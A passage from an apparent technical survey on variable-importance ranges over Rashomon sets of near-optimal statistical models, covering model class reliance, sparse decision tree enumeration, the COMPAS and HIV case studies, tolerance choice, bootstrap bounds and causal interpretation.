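Most model classes are infinite, so the analyst has to search for the ends of a range without listing every model. Fisher and colleagues use the ratio version of model reliance. To find the lower end, they choose a number γ and look for the model that minimizes

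γ × original loss + switched loss

If this minimum, h, is not negative, any model whose original loss is at most c has a reliance ratio of at least h/c − γ. Searching over γ gives the tightest limit. For X1 in the running example, with c = 1.05, the best choice is γ = 9. Then h = 11.05, so the ratio is at least 11.05/1.05 − 9 = 1.52. This agrees with the table, since a rise of 0.55 on a loss of 1.05 gives the same ratio.

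Under mild conditions, γ never has to be negative, so finding the lower end is no harder than an ordinary fit to an enlarged data set that contains both the real rows and the swapped ones. The upper end is harder to find because the search has to favor a high switched loss and can stop at a solution that is only locally optimal. Linear models under squared error avoid this problem because both losses are quadratic functions of the weights, and standard methods find the overall optimum.

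The same method works for *kernel models*, which can fit curves and interactions. A kernel model compares a new case with a set of reference cases and adds up the similarities, each multiplied by a weight, so its predictions are linear in those weights. Fisher and colleagues left the computation for neural networks as an open problem.

Smith, Mansilla and Goulding (2020), in *Model Class Reliance for Random Forests*, rearrange an already trained forest. To find the upper end of a variable's reliance range, they first look for *surrogate splits*, where splitting on that variable would divide the rows the same way as the existing split, and switch to the variable there. Then, from the trees in the forest that make the same predictions on every row, they pick the one that relies most on the variable and use it to replace the others. To find the lower end, they do the reverse. The rearranged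 forest makes the same predictions on the data as the original, so it stays in the Rashomon set even at zero tolerance.

Smith and colleagues tested the method on an outcome that depends on whether A and B differ, as in the two-coin example, with a third variable C that copies B. Every perfect model needs A, so shuffling A always lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points. For B and C, the drop can be anywhere from 0 to 50 points, depending on which one the model uses. The method recovered these ranges. In general, though, it can only use splits and trees from the original forest, so a wider search might find models that rely even more or even less on a given variable. They report that the ranges levelled off at a moderate number of trees.

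With small decision trees, an analyst can find every good tree instead of searching for the extremes. Xin, Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Whole Rashomon Set of Sparse Decision Trees*, score a tree by its error rate plus a penalty for each leaf. Even with ten yes-or-no predictors and at most four levels of splits, there are more than 9 × 10²⁰ possible trees. Their program, TreeFARMS, builds trees piece by piece and calculates the best score each unfinished tree could still achieve. If that score is too poor, the program discards the unfinished tree and every tree that could grow from it. Computing how much each remaining tree relies on a predictor then gives the exact range.

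In a survey about whether people would accept a coupon for a bar, the predictors for going to bars one to three times and four to eight times a month had importance ranges with the highest lower and upper ends, so they mattered most to all the good trees. Sometimes there are too many good trees to store, as with one setting on criminal records that gave 10¹², and the analyst has to draw a random sample. In tests where the full set was available, a quarter of the trees was usually enough to recover the importance range.

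Retraining a model repeatedly is a poor substitute for enumerating the good models. In 46 seconds on one small data set, a Bayesian method for sampling trees found 488 distinct trees, while TreeFARMS found about 10⁸ good ones. Most of the trees from random forests and other common methods were not good enough to belong to the Rashomon set. Someone who retrains a model 50 times and reports the spread of the importance scores may therefore miss most of the disagreement among good models.

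A moderately large set of models may still be enough to rank variables. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (2025) ranked variables by how much worse the best trees became without each one. It compared the rankings from the single best tree, the top 100 and the top 10,000 using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. On a bank data set, the τ with the 10,000-tree ranking was −0.22 for the single best tree and 0.64 for the top 100. The rankings from the top 100 and the top 10,000 had a τ of at least 0.7 on 17 data sets.

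Analysts can also count how many good models include each predictor. *From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (2026) did this for 1,000 near-optimal logistic regressions, each limited to 10 of 1,000 correlated predictors. Predictor 599 appeared in place of predictor 600 and had a similar importance score. This suggests that the two were nearly interchangeable, which analysts could not have seen from the single best regression alone.

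### What does a secret risk score rely on?

COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. Its formula is secret. It does not use race explicitly, but critics worry that it uses other variables that stand in for race. Fisher and colleagues used model class reliance to study COMPAS without access to its formula.

They took public records of 3,373 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and trained models to predict each defendant's COMPAS score for violent crime. The outcome was therefore the score itself and not whether the defendant reoffended. They divided the predictors into an "admissible" group (age, number of prior offences and whether the current charge was a felony) and an "inadmissible" group (race and sex). They used 500 defendants to choose the class of kernel models, the reference model and the tolerance, which was 10% of the cross-validated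 loss. The other 2,873 defendants gave these reliance ratios, where 1 means no reliance:

| Group | Reference model | Range over good models | 95% bootstrap interval for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and sex | 1.09 | 1.00 to 1.56 | 1.00 to 1.73 |
| Age, priors and felony charge | 2.78 | 1.77 to 3.61 | 1.62 to 3.96 |

Some good models ignore race and sex. Shuffling these two variables raises the loss of any good model by at most 56%, while shuffling the admissible group raises it by at least 77%. Leave-out importance cannot give these limits because it does not describe the other good models.

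To draw conclusions about COMPAS from these substitute models, Fisher and colleagues assume that the class contains at least one good model that relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS relies on them, or on proxies for them that are missing from the data. COMPAS itself doesn't have to belong to the class. If the assumption holds, COMPAS's reliance on race and sex lies within the range for the good models. They make the same assumption about the admissible variables and conclude that race and sex play somewhere between no role and a modest one, and matter less than the admissible variables.

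This is a weaker assumption than knowing the form of the secret formula, but nobody can check it without access to COMPAS. The upper end of 3.61 is the highest reliance any model in the class can have, however well it predicts, because the class limits the size of the weights. COMPAS could rely on the admissible variables more than that.

How the variables are grouped also matters. Arrest rates differ by race, so the number of prior offences can act as a stand-in for race, as Fisher and colleagues acknowledge. A low range of importance for race and sex therefore doesn't show that COMPAS is free of racial bias.

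Smith and colleagues repeated the analysis with random forests, looking at each variable separately. They again found good models that did not rely on race, so the result holds in two quite different model classes. The importance of age was less stable, with a much wider range at the original tolerance than at zero. At the original tolerance, other variables could partly replace age in the forests.

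### How good is good enough?

The main objection to these methods, as the result for age suggests, is that the analyst chooses the tolerance ε and the conclusion may depend on it. In the running example, the variables have a complete order at a tolerance of 0.03, a partial order at 0.05 and no order at 0.19. An analyst could therefore choose 0.05 to call X1 indispensable or 0.19 to call it replaceable.

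Published choices of tolerance vary widely. Fisher and colleagues used 10% of the loss, and Xin and colleagues used 5% for their importance ranges. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) used 15%, because the number of models in the set had stabilized around that point. Laberge and colleagues plot the share of possible statements that still hold as the tolerance grows, and look for an "elbow" after which the curve flattens, so that a slightly larger tolerance would overturn few statements. For the house prices, this gave an extra error of $200, which they consider negligible for houses costing between $50,000 and $500,000.

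The last two rules choose ε by the shape of a curve, which need not reflect how much error matters in practice. *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) treats the choice as dependent on the application. *Model Selection and Averaging* (2026) mentions setting ε by the rise in loss that would be acceptable in practice, or by a statistical rule based on whether models can be told apart. A hospital might take the first approach and accept a slightly worse model that avoids an expensive test, even if the data clearly show that it is worse. A scientist who wants to know which explanations the data have ruled out would need the statistical rule, and ε should then shrink as the sample grows.

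Defenders can reply that setting ε makes explicit a choice that is left implicit in other methods. Reporting one model ignores all the others, including those with the same loss. The analyst also doesn't have to settle on a single tolerance. The limits that Fisher and colleagues compute hold at every tolerance, so the analyst can draw the range as a curve and mark where it reaches zero reliance. In the running example, those points are 0.19 for X1 and 0.36 for X3, and readers can decide whether such a loss would be acceptable. This answers the objection well for the lower end of the range, but less well for the upper end, which keeps growing with ε and has no comparable point to mark.

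### How much depends on the class of models?

A variable that every good linear model needs may be unnecessary in a model class that can use the other variables in more complicated ways. *CASHomon Sets* (Ewald, Binder and colleagues, 2026) therefore builds Rashomon sets across several classes, including decision trees, boosted trees, neural networks, support vector machines and regularized regressions. The paper tries many settings for each algorithm and keeps every model within 5% of the best loss found in any class. To avoid training tens of thousands of models, its search method predicts which settings are likely to qualify and concentrates on those for which the prediction is uncertain.

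Ewald and colleagues compared their set of models, which spans several model classes, with the sparse trees from TreeFARMS on a version of the COMPAS data with only yes-or-no predictors. They scaled the importance scores so that each model's most important variable scored 1. Most of the sparse trees gave a score near 0 or near 1 to the variable that records whether a defendant had no prior offences. In the set that spans several classes, many of the scores for this variable lay between 0.25 and 0.6. The scores varied more in some data sets than in others, but the choice of model class affected them in all of the data sets. Ewald and colleagues conclude that importance ranges from a single class may be incomplete.

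They also found that the best model in a single class may not be close in accuracy to the best model available. On the breast cancer and car evaluation data, no tree-based model was accurate enough to enter their set. The TreeFARMS set contained sparse trees that were nearly as accurate as the best sparse tree, but other kinds of model predicted better. The range of a variable's importance across those trees therefore describes disagreement among mediocre models.

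Adding model classes doesn't always add variety. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set*, all 16 qualifying models for a data set of California house prices were boosted trees, even with a tolerance of 15%. The set from Ewald and colleagues also contains only models that an algorithm returned after training on the data. Since retraining finds so few of the good sparse trees, their importance ranges probably don't account for many good models within each class. Nobody has yet searched a class as broad as theirs completely, as TreeFARMS does for the narrower class of sparse trees.

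Allowing every possible function does not solve the problem either. Two functions can agree wherever there are data, and so have the same loss, yet give very different predictions for combinations that never occur. Shuffling creates those combinations, so the upper end of the importance range could be almost anything. The unrestricted score therefore requires some restriction on the class of functions, but that restriction can itself determine the answer, as the ceiling of 3.61 in the COMPAS study shows. The conditional score avoids the problem of combinations that never occur.

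Fisher and colleagues reply that a class may combine several kinds of model, and that the range then holds for any algorithm that returns a model from that class. An ordinary importance score also depends on the class but doesn't show how much. Their argument is strongest when the claim stays within the class, for example that every good linear model relies on X3. A claim about a secret formula or about nature also requires assuming that some good model in the class relies on the variable to the same degree as the formula or natural process, and a narrow range is not evidence for that assumption.

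## How can sampling error and disagreement between models be combined?

A 95% confidence interval shrinks towards a single number as the sample grows. Model class reliance, the range of a variable's importance over all models within a tolerance ε of a reference model, stays wide while ε is fixed. Analysts estimate both ends of this range from a sample, so the ends also have sampling error.

The table compares the two for the weights in a linear model of the running example. The ranges are population ranges around the best weights.

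| Weight | Kind of interval | 500 rows | 10,000 rows | Unlimited rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | 95% confidence interval | ±0.20 | ±0.04 | 0 |
| X1 | Range at a tolerance of 0.05 | ±0.51 | ±0.51 | ±0.51 |
| X3 | 95% confidence interval | ±0.09 | ±0.02 | 0 |
| X3 | Range at a tolerance of 0.05 | ±0.22 | ±0.22 | ±0.22 |

Sampling error and disagreement between models are closely related. Fisher and colleagues point out that a profile likelihood interval, a standard confidence interval for one parameter, is itself a range over a Rashomon set. It contains every value the parameter takes in models whose sample loss is close enough to the lowest. For a regression whose noise is normal with variance 1, "close enough" means within 3.84/n, where 3.84 is the square of 1.96 and n is the number of rows. With 500 rows, that is 0.0077. The weight on X3 can move by √0.0077, or 0.09, before the loss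 rises by that much, which gives the interval in the table.

An ordinary confidence interval comes from a tolerance that shrinks as the number of rows grows. A fixed tolerance of 0.05 gives intervals as wide as those from 77 rows, however many rows the analyst has.

### Does disagreement matter if one predictor is best?

If the goal is to estimate population importance as Williamson and colleagues define it, one can argue that disagreement between models is irrelevant. Under squared error, the best function is the average outcome for each combination of predictor values, and it is unique wherever data occur. That function and the best function without each variable in turn determine the importance scores. The model 0.5 X1 + 0.5 X2 + 0.6 X3 relies on X2, but its expected loss is 1.05, compared with 1 for the best function, and enough data will show that it is worse. A fixed tolerance would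 still include it however much data were collected.

The interval for leave-out importance can also show whether any near-optimal model ignores a predictor. The leave-out importance of X1, 0.19, is the smallest extra loss possible for any function that ignores X1. With 1,000 rows, the typical 95% interval was 0.13 to 0.25. Because this interval lies entirely above 0.05, an analyst willing to accept an extra loss of 0.05 can conclude that no acceptable model ignores X1, without searching the Rashomon set. The interval doesn't show how much the acceptable models rely on X1.

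One reply is that real data sets are too small to identify the best predictor. For example, the model 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3 has an excess loss of 0.032, but with 100 evaluation rows its average loss is lower than the best predictor's in about 19% of samples. The theory behind population intervals avoids this problem by assuming that the fitted models approach the best functions quickly. That assumption can fail badly, as it did for the default random forest in Zhao and Williamson's simulations.

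Another reply applies when the class of models is restricted. If the true relationship is curved and the class contains only straight lines, more data will identify the best straight line, but that line may rely on a variable more or less than the true function does. A line that predicts slightly worse may happen to rely on it by the right amount. Fisher and colleagues depend on this possibility when they assume that some good model in their class relies on a variable as much as COMPAS does.

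These replies justify different tolerances. If the only problem is too little data, the tolerance should shrink as the sample grows, and the result is a confidence interval for the best model. A fixed tolerance makes sense as an allowance for using the wrong class of models, but we can't tell from the sample how large it should be. A fixed tolerance also makes sense for choosing which model to use, as in the earlier hospital example.

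### Bounding the range from a sample

Suppose the analyst has settled on ε and wants to know the range in the population. Consider the model with the highest reliance in the population Rashomon set. In a particular sample, this model might look too inaccurate to qualify, or its reliance might look lower than it is. Theorem 4 of Fisher and colleagues allows for both errors. With reliance measured as a difference in loss, the steps are:

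1. Widen the tolerance from ε to ε + 2B × √(ln(3/δ)/(2n)). Here B is the largest possible difference between the losses of the extreme model and the reference model on one row, and δ is the accepted probability of error.
2. Find the lowest and highest reliance in the sample among all models within the wider tolerance.
3. Subtract an estimation term from the lowest value and add it to the highest. The term is (1 + 1/√2) × M × √(ln(6/δ)/n), where M is the largest possible loss on one row.

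Each end of the resulting range fails with probability at most δ. With δ = 0.05, the analyst can therefore be 95% confident in either end separately and 90% confident in both together. If B and M are both 1, as they are for a yes-or-no outcome scored by error rate, the two terms are:

| Rows | Added to the tolerance | Added at each end of the range |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.04 |

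With 500 rows, an analyst willing to accept an error rate 5 percentage points above the reference model's has to search all models up to 18 points worse than the reference. If reliance among those models ranged from 0.10 to 0.30, the final range would be −0.07 to 0.47. Reducing the extra 13-point search margin to 1 point would take about 82,000 rows.

The terms are large because the proof assumes almost nothing about the losses, but two good classifiers usually give the same answer for most people. With 500 rows, if the extreme model and the reference disagreed about only 10% of people, a normal approximation would widen the tolerance by about 0.03 instead of 0.13.

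Unlike the uniform bound described earlier, Theorem 4 doesn't need a covering number to limit the flexibility of the class. The extreme model at each end depends on the population and not on the sample, so the proof has to control the error for only those two models. A flexible class still produces wider ranges, because more of its models fit the sample well by chance and enter the search. If the search stops at a local optimum instead of the global one, the range can be too narrow and the guarantee no longer applies.

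Theorem 4 gives only an outer bound, so the estimated range could still be wider than necessary if the most extreme models in the sample are there only because they overfit. A companion theorem gives an inner bound by narrowing the tolerance but, unlike Theorem 4, requires a covering number. If the two tolerances give nearly the same range in the sample, the estimate is probably close to the truth.

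Setting ε to zero in this argument, with slightly larger terms, gives an interval for the reliance of the best model in the class. Its tolerance shrinks like 1/√n, while that of the profile likelihood interval shrinks like 1/n. Going from 500 to 10,000 rows therefore divides the tolerance by about 4.5 here and by 20 for the profile likelihood interval. But this interval doesn't require the analyst to know the form of the noise or have enough rows for a large-sample approximation.

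### Bootstrapping the range

To analyze real data, Fisher and colleagues use the bootstrap instead. They set aside part of the data to choose the reference model, then draw 500 bootstrap samples from the rest. In each sample, they find the lowest and highest reliance among the good models. The final interval runs from the 2.5th percentile of the lowest values to the 97.5th percentile of the highest.

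They tested this on a curved relationship between two correlated predictors and an outcome, using only linear models. The target was the reliance of the true, curved function. They increased the curvature in steps from 0 to 0.5 and set the tolerance at 10% of the noise variance. For comparison, they used a standard bootstrap, which fits one linear model to each resample and reports how much reliance varies across the fitted models.

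At a curvature of 0.3, the standard intervals began to lose coverage, while the intervals from the Rashomon set still had the intended 95%. At 0.4 and above, both methods failed. The more robust intervals from the Rashomon set were about two to four times as wide as the standard ones.

The failures occurred mainly because the population range itself missed the target. No linear model within the tolerance relied on the predictor as much as the curved function did. Sampling error was not the main cause, since at least 95.9% of the bootstrap intervals in every setting contained the whole population range. Larger samples generally made the coverage errors worse because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. A bootstrap can account for a small sample, but it does not show when ε is too small to make up for a poor class of models.

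The COMPAS intervals reported earlier came from the same procedure. For both groups of variables, disagreement between models accounts for more than three quarters of the final width. With 2,873 defendants in the analysis, collecting more records would not have narrowed these intervals much.

### From a range to a distribution

The ends of a range depend on the most extreme models, which can change completely from one sample to the next. Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023) show this in *The Rashomon Importance Distribution* with Monk 3, an artificial classification problem with six attributes. The outcome is positive if attribute 5 equals 3 and attribute 4 equals 1, or if attribute 5 is not 4 and attribute 2 is not 3. Five percent of the outcomes are wrong.

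They drew 500 bootstrap samples from one data set of 124 rows and found all the good sparse decision trees for each. Some samples had ten good trees and others had more than ten thousand. In one sample, reliance on attribute 2 ranged from −0.1 to 0.33, which suggests that a tree can be good without relying on it. In another it ranged from 0.33 to 0.36, which suggests that every good tree relies on it. An analyst with only one of these samples could not have known from it that the other conclusion was possible.

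Their alternative, the *Rashomon Importance Distribution* (RID), keeps the importance scores from all the good models in all the samples:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample of n rows from the data.
2. Find every model in the class whose loss on that sample is within ε of the lowest.
3. Compute the importance of Xj to each of these models, using the same sample.
4. For each possible importance value k, record the share of the models whose importance is k or less.
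5. Repeat this for B bootstrap samples and average the shares.

The result is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 as k increases. The analyst can use it to find the median importance, the quartiles, or the share of importance above zero. The method works with most importance measures, including conditional permutation, but only for model classes where a program can find the whole Rashomon set. In 2023 these classes were decision trees, linear models and close relatives of linear models.

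Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four artificial problems with a total of 28 predictors. It separated all the relevant predictors from the irrelevant ones, but so did four other methods, including permutation importance with random forests. In a harder test, they checked whether an interval from one data set contained each predictor's importance to the true function, calculated on 500 new data sets. RID's intervals did so 95% of the time. The competing methods included bootstrapped scores from single models and Dong and Rudin's importance cloud without resampling. Each of them almost always missed the importance of at least one predictor.

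They also compared intervals for the same predictor across 50 independent data sets, dividing the length shared by two intervals by the total length they cover. On the problems with noise, the median ratio was 0.69 for RID and below 0.55 for both model class reliance and the importance clouds.

The 95% coverage is encouraging, but the method doesn't guarantee it, and coverage could be quite different on other problems. The intervals were box-and-whisker ranges, which extend 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles beyond each quartile. For a normal distribution, such a range would contain 99.3% of the values. The predictors in the four problems also seem to have been independent of one another, so the test didn't include a stand-in like X2.

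Donnelly and colleagues prove that the estimated distribution approaches the one for the true function under two conditions. The distribution of losses across models in the Rashomon set must approach that of the true function's loss, and models that match its loss must also match its importance scores. In a large sample, a fixed tolerance usually violates the first condition, because the set continues to include models that are worse than the true function. Researchers therefore still have to choose between a fixed tolerance and one that shrinks.

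### What does a probability of 78.4% mean?

Donnelly and colleagues applied RID to HIV, which can lie dormant in human cells. Researchers want to find genes they could target to reactivate it. The data described 74,031 infected cells from two donors. The analysis used all 7,307 cells with a high level of HIV RNA and an equal number of randomly chosen cells with a low level. It kept the 100 measurements that individually best separated the two groups, and used sparse decision trees and permutation importance.

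A gene called LINC00486 ranked first, with a 78.4% probability that its importance was above zero. No earlier research had connected it with HIV, but a link is plausible because the gene can enhance Epstein–Barr virus infection by activating a protein complex that also regulates HIV. Three other genes that RID highlighted already had known links to HIV, which supports using the method to find candidates. Most of the measurements had very low importance, which is also useful to know because follow-up experiments cost tens of thousands of dollars per donor.

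The 78.4% is the share of good trees with a positive reliance on the gene, averaged over the bootstrap samples. Every good tree within a sample counts equally, and every sample counts equally however many good trees it has. Suppose one sample has 10 good trees, 9 of which rely on a gene, and another has 10,000, of which 1,000 do. RID averages 90% and 10% to get 50%, although only about 10% of all the trees rely on the gene.

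This is not a *posterior probability*, the probability that a statement is true given the data and prior beliefs. A Bayesian analysis would normally give more weight to a model that fits better, whereas RID gives the best and worst acceptable trees in a sample the same weight. The probability also depends on which models the class contains. Allowing deeper trees would add many models to the count and could change the probability, even with the same cells and genes.

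It isn't a p-value either, because it doesn't compare the data with what would happen if the gene had no importance. The running example shows how misleading it could be to treat it as one. If all linear models within some tolerance of the best one are weighted equally by volume in the space of weights, as RID does for a continuous class, about 86% of them have a positive permutation importance for X2, even with unlimited data. This holds at every tolerance above zero, although the best model doesn't use X2. Among the good models, weight tends to shift between X1 and X2, which usually gives X2 a positive score.

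The 86% shows that a high share above zero is compatible with a population importance of zero, but it is not a benchmark for the HIV study, because a sparse tree can leave a gene out completely. With conditional permutation, X2 would have a population importance of exactly zero in all of those linear models. Repeating the HIV analysis with conditional permutation would help show whether LINC00486 carries information of its own or stands in for other genes.

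However, the reliance range for LINC00486 included zero in 96.2% of the study's bootstrap samples. Donnelly and colleagues give this as a reason to prefer RID, since the range alone would almost never have singled out the gene. They describe their result as evidence that the gene is *necessary* for good models, but it supports only the weaker claim that most good trees in this class use the gene. A range that includes zero means the data did not show that every good tree needs it.

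The number of bootstrap samples, 738, comes from a bound on the error of the simulation. To get within t of the value that infinitely many bootstrap samples would give, with probability 1 − δ, the analyst needs

B ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2t²)

For t = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound requires 738 samples. It applies to one gene and one importance value at a time. Covering all 100 measurements at once by dividing δ by 100 would take 1,659 samples.

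Neither number measures how the result would change with new patients. The formula doesn't contain the number of cells or donors, so 738 would be enough for a data set of any size. Resampling cells shows how the results vary between cells from these two donors, but two donors provide almost no information about how people differ. An interval of 78.4% ± 5% would therefore describe only the precision of the computation.

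### Confidence sets for the models themselves

Another approach is to identify which models could belong to the Rashomon set, given the data, before computing any importance scores. *Model Selection and Averaging* does this for linear regressions with normally distributed noise by constructing two sets of candidate models. With 95% confidence, every model in the *inner* set is truly near-optimal, and every near-optimal model is in the *outer* set.

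To construct the inner and outer sets, the method computes a lower and an upper limit for how far each candidate exceeds the allowed risk. A candidate enters the inner set if its upper limit is at or below zero, and it is left out of the outer set only if its lower limit is above zero. The limits hold simultaneously for all candidates and all values of the tolerance ε, so the analyst can compare results for several values before choosing one without invalidating the confidence level. This partly answers the objection that ε is arbitrary.

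*Risk* here means the expected squared distance between a fitted regression and the true average outcome, so it excludes the noise. In the running example with 500 rows, each estimated weight adds 1/500, or 0.002, to the risk. A regression on X1 and X3 has a risk of 0.004, and adding X2 raises it to 0.006. That is a 50% increase in risk, but the expected squared prediction error rises only from 1.004 to 1.006. A 50% tolerance is therefore much stricter for risk than for prediction error.

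Suppose the candidates add predictors in the order X1, X3, X2, the noise variance is known, and the tolerance is 20%. The true Rashomon set then contains only the regression on X1 and X3. In a typical sample, the data are consistent with X2 contributing anything from zero to about 0.017. If it contributes nothing, the regression with all three predictors has 50% more risk than the regression on X1 and X3. If it contributes 0.017, the regression on X1 and X3 has 3.5 times the risk of the regression with all three. The inner set is therefore empty, and the outer set contains both regressions.

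More rows would not resolve this, because the uncertainty about X2 and the error added by estimating its weight both shrink at the rate 1/n. *Model Selection and Averaging* acknowledges that weak predictors can leave a wide gap between the inner and outer sets even when the coverage is valid.

Both regressions in the outer set contain X3, so the analyst can be 95% confident that every near-optimal candidate uses X3. To give a range for how much these candidates rely on X3, the analyst would also have to estimate each model's reliance and allow for the error in those estimates, as Theorem 4 does.

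For decision trees, the main obstacle to combining resampling with Rashomon sets is computing time, because the analyst must find a new set for every bootstrap sample. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* presents a program that generates trees in order, starting with the best, and can stop after any number of them. It found complete Rashomon sets up to 100 times as fast as TreeFARMS, the program described earlier.

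The paper's comparison of variable rankings, mentioned earlier, also gives some idea of how many trees an analyst needs. It covered 29 data sets, each resampled 20 times. The table shows agreement with the ranking from the best 10,000 trees. For the top five variables, the measure is the *Jaccard index*, the number of variables in both lists divided by the number in either. Two lists that share four of their five variables score 4/6, or 0.67.

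| Trees used | Data sets with a top-five Jaccard index of at least 0.8 | Data sets with a full-ranking τ of at least 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Best tree only | 19 of 29 | 5 of 29 |
| Best 100 trees | 26 of 29 | 17 of 29 |

A hundred trees are usually enough to identify the top five variables, but the order of all the variables is much less stable. These comparisons show only how the ranking depends on the number of trees. A ranking could be almost identical for 100 and 10,000 trees in every resample of the same data and still change from one resample to the next, as the reliance ranges did in the Monk 3 data.

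## What does a significant importance value say about the world?

The HIV researchers wanted genes that they could target to reactivate the virus, but the scores that put LINC00486 first measure only how much models rely on it for prediction. A reader who sees a high score, especially one labelled significant, might conclude any of the following:

- A model uses the gene to make its predictions.
- The gene adds predictive information that the other measurements lack.
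- The gene makes a large difference.
- Changing the gene's activity would change the virus's activity.

Each of these claims needs its own evidence. In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) separate several such claims by asking when a variable is irrelevant. A variable is irrelevant to a prediction function if the function does not depend on it, and causally irrelevant if changing it would not affect the outcome.

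### Using a variable and adding information

A fitted model can rely significantly on a variable that adds nothing to the others, as in the earlier model 0.6 X1 + 0.4 X2 + 0.6 X3. A variable can also seem to add information because the class of models is too simple. In an example from Raskutti and colleagues, X1 is spread evenly between −1 and 1, and both X2 and the outcome equal X1 squared. X1 determines X2, so X2 adds no information once X1 is known. But a linear regression on X1 alone predicts no better than a constant, so dropping X2 from a regression on both variables raises the expected squared error from 0 to 0.089. That increase is the correct importance of X2 for linear models, but its importance in the population is zero.

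The difference between using a variable and carrying its information also matters for fairness. *Demographic parity* requires a model's predictions to be unrelated to race. *Counterfactual fairness* requires a person's prediction to stay the same if their race, and everything it affects, were changed. Raskutti and colleagues treat each criterion as a different kind of zero importance. A model that does not rely on race can violate both if it uses the number of prior offences, as the COMPAS example suggested.

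### Significant but tiny

Even a trivial importance becomes significant in a large enough sample. If the running example had one more predictor, independent of the others, with a coefficient of 0.02, the generalised covariance measure would detect it in 80% of samples of about 20,000 rows. Yet a person one standard deviation above average on this predictor has an expected outcome only 0.02 higher, while the outcome has a standard deviation of about 1.5.

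The same thing happens when researchers use significance to decide which variables to study. In some genetic experiments, they suppress one gene at a time and record how the activity of all the others changes. Some researchers then judge prediction models only on the genes whose response passes a significance test. Raskutti and colleagues point out that the test detects smaller responses as the sample grows, until every gene that responds at all passes. Two laboratories could therefore evaluate the same model on different genes just because one sequenced more cells.

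### Same data, different causes

The equation for the running example describes how Y varies with the predictors, but not what causes what. The table gives three causal accounts that fit the equation equally well.

| What causes what | Effect on Y of raising X2 by 1 | Effect on Y of raising X3 by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X1 causes X2; X1 and X3 cause Y | 0 | 0.6 |
| X2 causes X1; X1 and X3 cause Y | 0.9 | 0.6 |
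| X1 causes X2 and Y; an unmeasured H causes X3 and Y | 0 | 0 |

In the last row, H has variance 1, X3 is 0.8 H plus independent noise, and Y is X1 + 0.75 H plus noise with variance 0.80. The four measured variables have the same distribution under all three accounts. The leave-out importance is therefore 0 for X2 and 0.36 for X3 under all three, and no test on the measured variables can distinguish the accounts, however large the sample.

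The middle row is a version of the mediator example in *Null importance*, where a variable affects the outcome only through another measured variable. A drug that works entirely by lowering blood pressure would have zero leave-out importance if the predictors included blood pressure measured after treatment.

Random assignment removes part of the problem. Raskutti and colleagues prove that a randomly assigned variable is associated with the outcome exactly when it has a causal effect on the outcome's distribution. But this result applies to the variable considered alone, without adjusting for other predictors. Even in a randomized trial, an analyst who includes the later blood pressure readings could conclude that an effective drug is unimportant.

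Few importance analyses have random assignment. Burk and colleagues state that feature importance does not imply a causal effect. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) gives the same warning about models fitted to observational data, because omitted variables can distort these models. It still describes high scores as useful for choosing what to study next.

### When reliance measures a treatment effect

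Proposition 19 of Fisher and colleagues identifies a case in which permutation importance does have a causal meaning. The variable is a treatment T, which is 1 for treated people and 0 for everyone else, and C stands for characteristics recorded before treatment. The model must be the true average outcome for each combination of T and C, and the loss is squared error. Then:

reliance ratio = 1 + (variance of T / unexplained variance) × sum over t = 0 and 1 of [ (average effect among people with T = t)² + variance of the effect among people with T = t ]

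The "effect" in the variance term is the average treatment effect for people with the same characteristics C. The unexplained variance is the variation in the outcome that remains once T and C are known.

The formula comes from swapping the treatment values of two random people. If both were treated or both untreated, their predictions don't change. Otherwise, each person's prediction changes by the treatment effect for people with their characteristics, and the expected squared error rises by the square of that effect. The average squared effect equals the square of the average effect plus the variance of the effect, which are the two terms in the brackets.

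The causal reading needs two assumptions. *Ignorability* means that among people with the same characteristics, who gets the treatment is unrelated to how they would fare with or without it. *Positivity* means that every combination of characteristics includes some treated and some untreated people.

If ignorability fails, the same arithmetic applies to the difference in average outcome between treated and untreated people with the same characteristics, but that difference is no longer the treatment effect. A drug with no effect that doctors give mainly to the sickest patients would have a ratio above 1 if nobody recorded how sick the patients were. Positivity fails if, for example, doctors treat everyone over 80, which leaves no untreated people over 80 for comparison.

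The formula also shows how a treatment with an average effect of zero can be important. Suppose the unexplained variance is 4:

| Treatment | Share treated | Average effect | Reliance ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 for everyone | 50% | 2 | 1.50 |
| Adds 2 for women and subtracts 2 for men | 50% | 0 | 1.50 |
| Subtracts 2 for everyone | 50% | −2 | 1.50 |
| Adds 2 for everyone | 1% | 2 | 1.02 |

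The table assumes equal numbers of men and women, assigned to treatment at random. The drug that helps women and harms men has an average effect of zero, but the model needs data on who took it to predict well. If nobody had recorded sex, the drug's ratio would be 1. The score doesn't show whether a treatment helps or harms, because it squares the effects. The treatment in the last row has the same effect per person as the one in the first, but almost no importance, because so few people receive it. An importance score is therefore a poor guide to how much a treatment would do for someone who took it.

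### What if the key variable is missing?

If nobody had measured X1 in the running example, the leave-out importance of X2 would be 0.81 instead of 0. This is the correct value for a population described only by X2 and X3, and a confidence interval would rightly exclude zero. A reader couldn't tell from the interval that measuring another variable would make X2 redundant.

Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) give an example in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*, using credit data from the Fair Isaac Corporation (FICO). When the share of a borrower's accounts that carry a balance was the only predictor, its importance interval excluded zero, but the interval included zero after they added other predictors.

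A missing variable can also hide a relevant predictor. In an example from Donnelly and colleagues, X1, X2 and an unmeasured U are fair coin tosses, each recorded as 0 or 1. The outcome equals X1 if U is 0, but if U is 1, the outcome is 1 when X1 and X2 differ and 0 when they match. Without U, the lowest possible error rate is 25%, and always predicting X1 achieves it. So X2 has a leave-out importance of zero under this loss, even though the outcome depends on it in half the population.

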